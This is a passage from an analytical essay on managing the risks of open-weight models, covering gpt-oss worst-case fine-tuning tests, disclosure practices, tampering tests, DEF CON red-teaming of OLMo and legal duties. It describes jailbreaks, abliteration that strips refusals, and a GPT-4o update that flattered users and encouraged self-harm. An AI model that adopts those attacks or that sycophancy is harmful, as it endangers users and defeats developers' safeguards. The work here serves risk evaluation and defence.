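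Leaving the rival models without fine-tuning makes the comparison unequal, but it probably makes gpt-oss look worse. If fine-tuning had raised the rivals' scores, the gap between them and the altered gpt-oss would have been even smaller. Wallace and colleagues also make this point, and it is a good response to the charge that they understated the effect of the release.

If fine-tuning can greatly improve Kimi K2, existing open-weight models already posed more risk than OpenAI's scores suggest, and nobody had measured that risk. Underestimating the risk from existing models makes gpt-oss appear to add more. Correcting the estimate would therefore strengthen the case for releasing gpt-oss, but it would also make the overall situation look worse.

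### Small steps can add up

Wallace and colleagues accept that Bengio and colleagues' warning about small increases in risk applies to their own argument. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 40 on a test of dangerous ability, and a model that scores 60 is capable enough to cause serious harm. If five developers in turn each release a model that scores 4 points higher than the previous best, the fifth model will score 60, even though each developer can truthfully say that its own release changed little.

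Wallace and colleagues therefore advise developers to also consider absolute risk, because a series of releases could gradually push open-weight models to High or beyond.

OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, which it modestly outperformed in SecureBio's tests. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during testing, so OpenAI added them to most of its comparisons and concluded that they had largely closed the gap. Their release lowered the estimated marginal risk of gpt-oss, although the model itself was no less capable than before.

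OpenAI can reply that its first question guards against this, because a model that reached High after fine-tuning would have failed however good its rivals were. This safeguard is sound in principle and makes the case for releasing gpt-oss much stronger than the marginal-risk argument alone would. But it depends on a fixed threshold, and OpenAI's is private and partly a matter of judgement. METR suggests that developers disclose concrete thresholds to the public or outside reviewers before testing, so that nobody can adjust them to suit a result.

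Tse and colleagues argue that developers should set lower risk thresholds for open-weight models because they can't add protections after release. They also note that nobody has yet set out thresholds specifically for these models. OpenAI applied the same High threshold to gpt-oss as to its closed models.

One company's limit also doesn't restrict other developers. If another developer released a model that reached High, OpenAI could argue for releasing a similar model on the grounds of marginal risk, even though the absolute limit would count against doing so.

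### What has changed since August 2025

For gpt-oss itself, the marginal-risk argument has become stronger. Attackers can now download much more capable models, including GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so they have less reason to choose gpt-oss. People still use it widely, though. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports more than 3 million monthly downloads of the larger model.

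The finding that a fine-tuned open-weight model stayed below High is weak evidence about these newer models. In the government tests described in the previous section, leading open-weight models were roughly four to eight months behind the best closed ones. OpenAI was treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology by July 2025. If the same lag applied to biology, open-weight models would have caught up with ChatGPT Agent by about March 2026. *Open Technical Problems* cites an older estimate of 6 to 12 months, which would make the date July 2026 at the latest. This inference is rough because the 2026 tests concentrated on hacking and general ability, and a model's score in one field doesn't determine its score in another. Still, it would be unwise to assume that fine-tuning GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 would produce results as reassuring as OpenAI's.

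The hacking results are probably the most outdated. In August 2025, no model could complete any of OpenAI's simulated attacks unaided. In 2026, Kimi K3 was given initial access and succeeded once at the 32-step attack described in the previous section. Many of gpt-oss's failures came from weak general skills, such as time management and tool use, so a developer that repeated the experiment with a better agent would start from a much higher baseline.

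Wallace and colleagues wrote that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open-weight models might reach the High capability level, and developers would then need new ways to release models safely. They suggested tamper-resistant training and more investment in society's defences against biological and cyber threats. Tamper-resistant training methods have so far been fairly easy to defeat.

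### Tests of later open-weight models

*Open Technical Problems* (2026) says that, to its authors' knowledge, gpt-oss is the only frontier open-weight model whose developer has reported malicious fine-tuning before release. Other developers may have run such tests without publishing them, or published them where its authors didn't look. But a group of more than 20 specialists, some of them at the UK AI Security Institute and Hugging Face, would probably have heard of a prominent example.

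Outside researchers have done similar work on models that were already public. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) tested models trained on biological sequences instead of text, including Evo 2, whose developers had excluded some hazardous data. The researchers found that fine-tuning might restore harmful capabilities. Even without fine-tuning, a simple program that read Evo 2's internal activations could predict properties such as virulence about as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. Such results can warn other developers, but they come too late to affect the tested model's release.

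Support for pre-release testing is growing. *Guardrails Under Test*, from CTC at West Point, calls for developers to test how well refusals resist abliteration before an open release. Tse and colleagues go further and call worst-case fine-tuning a necessary step. Their view carries some weight because Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, wrote the framework with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. It will carry more weight if Z.ai publishes such tests for its next model.

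Few developers have OpenAI's specialist data or training system, which may keep them from repeating its tests in full. But any company able to train a leading open-weight model could run a smaller version that only removes refusals and adds a browser, the two steps that helped most in biology.

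## What developers and red-teamers report

Outsiders can argue about OpenAI's worst-case tests because OpenAI published its methods and many of its results. Most developers of open-weight models publish much less about safety. A business choosing a model relies largely on the model card or technical report, which may give scores without the settings used to produce them.

### What OpenAI disclosed about gpt-oss

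| Question | What the gpt-oss model card contains |
|---|---|
| What did the developer filter from the training data? | Harmful material, especially on biosecurity, using GPT-4o's filters. No figure for how much they removed. |
| Which system message did the testers use? | The default one for general capability tests. None named for the refusal and jailbreak tests. |
| What happened after tampering? | Biology and hacking results for the larger model. None for the smaller one. |
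| Who reviewed the tests from outside? | Three named reviewers of the fine-tuning method, and the urgent advice OpenAI declined. |

This is fuller than most model cards, but the refusal scores are still hard to interpret. OpenAI sent the models requests for forbidden content and had other language models judge the answers. It published the scores without the number of requests or a margin of error. The score is the share of answers that were not unsafe, so a useless answer counts the same as a refusal.

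For non-violent illicit requests, gpt-oss-20b scored 98.3% on OpenAI's standard test and 65.6% on a newer test made of longer conversations that are closer to real use. OpenAI made the newer test difficult on purpose, and it says recent models do so well on the standard test that the results are no longer very informative, so neither figure is the model's true rate of safe answers. A company that quoted only the 98.3% would mislead its customers, even though the figure is accurate.

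### What other developers disclose

In July 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues described what three large open-weight developers had published about safety testing. Meta said it had assessed its Llama models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but gave neither methods nor results. Alibaba's report on Qwen 2.5 had a short section showing that the model rarely complied with requests about crime, fraud, pornography and privacy. DeepSeek reported no safety tests for R1. As far as the researchers knew, neither Meta nor Alibaba had tried to remove their models' safeguards before testing.

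That description is out of date in at least one respect. DeepSeek published a paper on R1 in *Nature* two months later, and Tse and colleagues cite it as an example of good practice because it went through peer review.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports a broader survey. The researchers selected the ten organisations with the most Hugging Face downloads among those that had released a language model in 2025, and read the documentation for each one's most popular model from that year. They recorded how much each developer had written about choosing training data for safety.

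| Text on safe data curation | Models |
|---|---|
| A dedicated section | Granite 3.3 (IBM) |
| A paragraph | gpt-oss, Nemotron Nano (Nvidia), Phi-4 (Microsoft) |
| One to three sentences | Qwen3, Gemma 3 |
| Nothing | DeepSeek R1, EXAONE Deep (LG), LLaDA 8B, GLM-4.5 |

Only OpenAI reported tests after tampering. None of the ten developers mentioned tamper-resistant training, a staged release or a method for tracing copies.

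The survey measured how much developers wrote, not the quality of their safety work. Some of the longer passages concern safety training late in a model's development, which an attacker can undo more easily than data filtering at the start. The researchers also warn that a developer may have taken a precaution without writing about it. Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia had released separate models for screening harmful content, but the survey left these out because users can switch them off. Even so, a buyer can't assume that a developer ran a test it didn't report.

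Disclosure doesn't seem to have improved much since. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four evaluation practices suited to open-weight models and reviewed 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four, and most met none.

A written policy is also a poor guide to what a developer will publish. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that Meta released its most advanced open-weight models that year without publishing an assessment of them against its own safety framework. Meta had not promised in the framework to publish one.

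Z.ai has changed its practice more visibly. Its GLM-4.5 documentation mentioned none of the five kinds of safeguard in the survey. For GLM-5.3, released in 2026, it first let vetted security partners test the model, then offered wider access through its own service, and published the weights last. This account comes from Tse and colleagues' framework, which Z.ai co-wrote and which does not include the partners' findings.

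### A checklist for chemical and biological tests

A report can contain dozens of scores without enough detail for a specialist to judge the tests behind them. To address this, McCaslin and colleagues proposed *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard with 28 criteria in six categories, and included examples of good reporting. Developers can use the criteria as a checklist while writing a report, and outsiders can use them to assess the finished version.

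The first version covers only benchmark tests of chemical and biological capability. It would help a reader assess gpt-oss's biology scores, but not its refusal rates or hacking results. It also assesses only the quality of reporting, so a developer could meet every criterion with a model that is unsafe to release.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three reports that AI developers published in spring 2025 with the STREAM reporting standard. The reports came out before McCaslin and colleagues published the standard, so any gaps show what reporting was like without it rather than a failure to comply. The comparison covers only public documents. Several developers already give fuller details privately to government institutes, but that doesn't help an independent biologist who might have spotted a mistake.

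### What a report on tampering should contain

No comparable standard exists for tampering tests. *Open Technical Problems* describes several difficulties that a standard would have to address. The first is that researchers measure the effort behind an attack in different units: training steps, tokens, computing power or human labour. "Withstood 500 steps" could mean 2,000 training examples or 50,000, depending on how many the tester used in each step. A report should give enough of these quantities for readers to convert between them.

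Researchers have concentrated on fine-tuning, but people also alter models in other ways that may weaken their safeguards. They store weights less precisely to save memory (quantization), delete parts of a model (pruning), average it with another model (merging) and train a new model on its answers (distillation). Quantization deserves particular attention because many people do it just to fit a model on their computer. Testers who cover only fine-tuning should say so in the sentence that gives the score.

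Testers can't try every combination of attack and setting, and researchers don't yet know which combinations are redundant. Without a common set of attacks, a developer might build a superficial defence against the ones it plans to report. Like any worst-case score, the result of simulated tampering is a lower bound on what an attacker could extract and should be reported as one, though Tse and colleagues describe it as an upper bound.

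Test results also go out of date. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts whenever a developer materially changes the training data, post-training, architecture, tools or form of release. If a developer tests a model as a hosted service and then publishes the weights, the old safety assessment no longer covers how people can use the model, even though the model is unchanged.

They also want model cards to disclose whether a model reasons at length before answering, whether safety monitoring covers the whole chain of thought or only the final answer, and what risk remains. For open-weight models, this disclosure covers only the developer's own set-up, so a business that runs the model has to report its own monitoring, if it has any.

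*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends reporting a tester's access separately from the model's behaviour. Suppose testers break an open model's safeguards in 60% of attempts and a closed model's in 20%. If they could edit the open model's weights but only send messages to the closed one, the figures don't show which model has the stronger refusal training. *EvalSafetyGap* also favours attack procedures that others can repeat and fixed versions of the weights, both of which are easier to provide with open models.

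### Audits with full access

Readers of a model card usually have to trust the developer's claims, such as that it removed all text about a dangerous virus from its training data. Cryptographers are working on methods that would let a developer prove facts about its training, such as the exclusion of certain data, without revealing the rest. According to *Open Technical Problems*, such a proof currently takes far too much computing power for a model with billions of parameters.

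An outside auditor is a more practical check. The UK AI Security Institute names data curation and full-access audits as two of the most important techniques for managing the risks of open-weight models. Curation reduces the risk of a release, and audits measure that risk accurately before the developer decides whether to release the model. The institute adds that other techniques help and that future research could change this judgement.

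The case for giving auditors full access is strong when the weights are about to become public. Companies often restrict access to protect trade secrets in the weights, but a developer that plans to publish them soon has little reason to withhold them from an auditor. The training data and filtering code may still be secret. An auditor who sees only the weights can measure what the model knows, but can't easily tell whether gaps in its knowledge are due to filtering or chance.

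The institute has also written an example checklist of questions for developers to summarise how they managed a release's risks. A self-completed checklist is much cheaper than an audit but much easier to get wrong, so it works best as a list of claims for an auditor to check.

### Testing a model card at DEF CON

In August 2024, the organisers of a red-teaming contest at DEF CON, a hacking convention in Las Vegas, told attendees that they would fail to find flaws in OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. The contest paired OLMo with a separate model, WildGuard, to enforce its guardrails. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, published an account by the winner of the prize for best single submission.

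The winner began with a jailbreak, switching between languages and formats until the model described a biological attack. The judges asked for more statistics and then paid a bounty. On the second day, the organisers added a harder tier for flaws, which they distinguished from vulnerabilities, or ways past the guardrails. To show a flaw, a contestant had to prove that the model behaved worse than described in its model card, or that the card omitted a serious problem.

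The card contained claims such as a refusal rate of at least 95% for toxic questions about minority groups. One bad answer can't refute that, because the claim allows for up to 5% of them. Suppose a contestant asks 50 such questions and gets 5 bad answers. A model that truly refused 95% would do at least that badly about one time in ten. If the contestant asks 300 questions and gets 30 bad answers, the rate is the same, but the chance of a 95% model doing at least that badly is well under one in a thousand. The organisers therefore required hundreds of samples for the harder tier.

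The winning entry showed that OLMo would give legal advice and summarise laws that didn't exist. The contestant first submitted eight prompts, and a judge asked for twenty. The developers then added a warning to the model card that the model might accidentally give professional advice, and that this advice should not replace a qualified person's.

The panel made the findings more reliable but also narrower. The organisers began requiring English submissions because the judges had trouble grading answers in languages such as Japanese and Korean. A flaw that appeared only in Korean would have gone unreported, even though anyone in Korea could download the model.

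In *To Err is AI* (2024), the organisers describe the event as a trial of coordinated flaw disclosure, a procedure that Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee proposed that year. It adapts a practice from computer security, in which someone who finds a vulnerability tells the maker privately and allows time for a fix before publishing. The proposal extends this practice to any case where an AI system fails to perform as people have reason to expect, even if no attacker is involved.

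Computer security took years to develop this custom, and the organisers warn that AI companies and the people who report flaws could also start out as adversaries, as some already have. *Open Technical Problems* notes that many open-weight developers welcome research and take part in flaw bounties, but that some major ones don't consistently promise not to take legal action against good-faith testers. Some also have licence terms or technical obstacles that hinder safety testing. Under such terms, the person best placed to report a flaw may not report it.

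### What happens after someone reports a flaw

In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o, a closed model, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version for all users, who didn't have to do anything to get it.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that nobody can ensure that every downloaded copy of a model's weights receives a safety update. People may also still be able to get a model elsewhere after it is taken off a hosting site. The NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications policy, gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral released through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls it.

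The developer can still publish a corrected version, which the UK AI Security Institute suggests could hasten the old one's decline, and stop offering the flawed version, which slows its spread. It can also add a warning to the documentation, as OLMo's developers did. An honest lawyer who reads that warning may stop using OLMo to look up statutes, though the model will still invent them as often as before.

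However, a warning may not reach people who use a modified copy. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that restrictions on an original model often disappear when someone uploads a derivative, and a new safety notice could easily get lost too. Software that infers a model's ancestry from its weights could help find the affected copies, but mapping all of Hugging Face with current methods would take millions of pairwise comparisons, according to *Open Technical Problems*.

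None of these measures stops someone who wants to keep using the flaw, and others may learn from a detailed public report which version to look for.

### Legal duties

The European Union's AI Act imposes binding duties on developers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice, completed in July 2025, explains how to meet them. According to Tse and colleagues, developers of open-weight models in the Act's "systemic risk" category, which is meant for the most advanced models, must evaluate and attack their models, track and report serious incidents, and maintain cybersecurity. Özcan and colleagues add that, because open-weight models are hard to monitor after release, the code emphasises safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users.

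Under the code, developers should also give outside evaluators appropriate access, but the code doesn't define "appropriate." For a model with published weights, giving evaluators less access than every downloader will have would make little sense.

According to Tse and colleagues, a downstream user who significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk becomes its legal provider, and so takes on these duties too. A travel company that fine-tunes a model on its bookings probably wouldn't qualify. Someone who removes a leading model's refusals arguably might, but regulators would struggle to enforce the duties against an anonymous account.

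In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found no enforceable US framework specifically for open-weight models, only voluntary guidance on managing AI risk. Chinese rules on generative AI applied to both open and closed models but dealt mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights. A Chinese standards committee, TC260, has since called on model providers and open-source communities to write shared rules, specify prohibited uses and tell users about the risks and responsibilities of downloading a model.

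### Rewriting a vague claim

Suppose a developer announces that its model "refuses 98% of harmful requests". The model, Larkspur 8B, and all its results are invented. A complete version of the claim might read:

> In March, the developer's testers ran Larkspur 8B, version 1.2 (file fingerprint attached), with its official chat template, its default system message (text attached) and the recommended sampling settings. The model does not write a chain of thought. The testers took 400 English requests from a public test set, 100 each on fraud, weapons, harassment and hacking, and sent each one once. An automated grader (version and instructions attached) marked 8 answers (2%) as harmful, with a 95% confidence interval of 1% to 4%. They did not test other languages, long conversations or outside tools.

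The testers then put the same 400 requests to the model under other conditions. The intervals again allow only for chance.

| Condition | Requests with a harmful answer | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Default system message, one try | 8 (2%) | 1–4% |
| No system message, one try | 26 (6.5%) | 4–9% |
| No system message, five published jailbreaks, ten tries with each | 92 (23%) | 19–27% |
| Refusals removed by abliteration, no system message, one try | 348 (87%) | 83–90% |

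The report should also state the budget and how the edit affected the model's general abilities. In this example, the abliteration took one engineer a day and $20 of computing power, and the model's score on a general science test fell from 61% to 60%. These figures show readers that the edit was cheap and left the model useful.

The announcement's 98% was correct, but it described only the first row. That figure would interest a company planning to host the model with the default message. A government deciding whether the release is dangerous would care more about the last row and about separate tests of whether the harmful answers would work.

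The intervals also don't account for the grader's mistakes. Suppose two people read all 8 answers that the grader judged harmful and agree with the grader on 6. They also read 100 of the other 392 and find 1 harmful answer that the grader missed. If that sample is typical, the grader missed about 4 in all, so the best estimate is 10 harmful answers. But because they found only one miss, the true number of misses could be anywhere from 1 to about 20. The uncertainty about the grader is larger than the interval in the first row suggests, and the testers could reduce it by reading more of the answers.

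Even a claim this detailed doesn't cover requests that differ from those in the test set. In the CSET account, the DEF CON winner asks whether a 95% refusal rate in testing will hold in a customer's own use, and whether a 90% rate for questions about left-handed people should change the model card. An interval can't answer those questions, which require knowledge of the intended use.

### The cost to small developers

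Most of the extra detail in the Larkspur report takes very little work to provide. The testers had to choose a system message and a template anyway, and recording them takes minutes. Abliteration is cheap, although a developer has to pay to have the answers graded. Specialist biology questions, expert graders and a long outside audit are much more expensive.

Tse and colleagues propose matching the amount of testing to the model's strength. A release that exceeded the best closed models would get the most intensive testing and an outside audit. One that matched them would get standardised tests, and one well below them would get a simplified evaluation. This is better than exempting small companies, since a small company can release a powerful model. A developer would need to do some initial testing to find out which group its model belongs to.

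European law has a similar principle. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) explains that if two evaluations are equally effective, regulators should prefer the less burdensome one. Applying this principle requires knowing how much each test costs and what it reveals, so the paper recommends that researchers document both. A small developer could then skip an expensive test by pointing to evidence that a cheaper one works as well.

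Reputation may be a bigger obstacle to publishing test results than money. A developer that publishes an 87% result after abliteration looks worse than a competitor that publishes nothing, even if the competitor's model would have done worse, at 95%. As long as reporting is voluntary, only candid developers face this disadvantage. Requiring every developer to report the same basic test would remove much of it.

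### The danger of publishing attack details

Other researchers need the exact prompts and settings to reproduce an attack, but publishing them also helps anyone who wants to use it. A red-teamer who attacks a closed model can wait for the developer to fix the problem before publishing. If the weights are open, waiting gives hosting companies time to add defences, but the attack will keep working against old copies.

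That is a reason to withhold some details, though not the results. A business can usually judge the risk from the type of attack, its cost, its success rate and the test conditions. Red-teamers can give the working prompts to the developer, the main hosting companies and a government institute. Keeping the prompts private makes independent checking harder, as with Cisco's, so at least one outside group should repeat the test and publish whether it got the same result.

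Withholding a method makes less sense when it is already widespread. Dombrowski and colleagues published working programs for removing refusals, which people could already remove with other free tools. They also published the questions they used to test for dangerous compliance, but not the answers.
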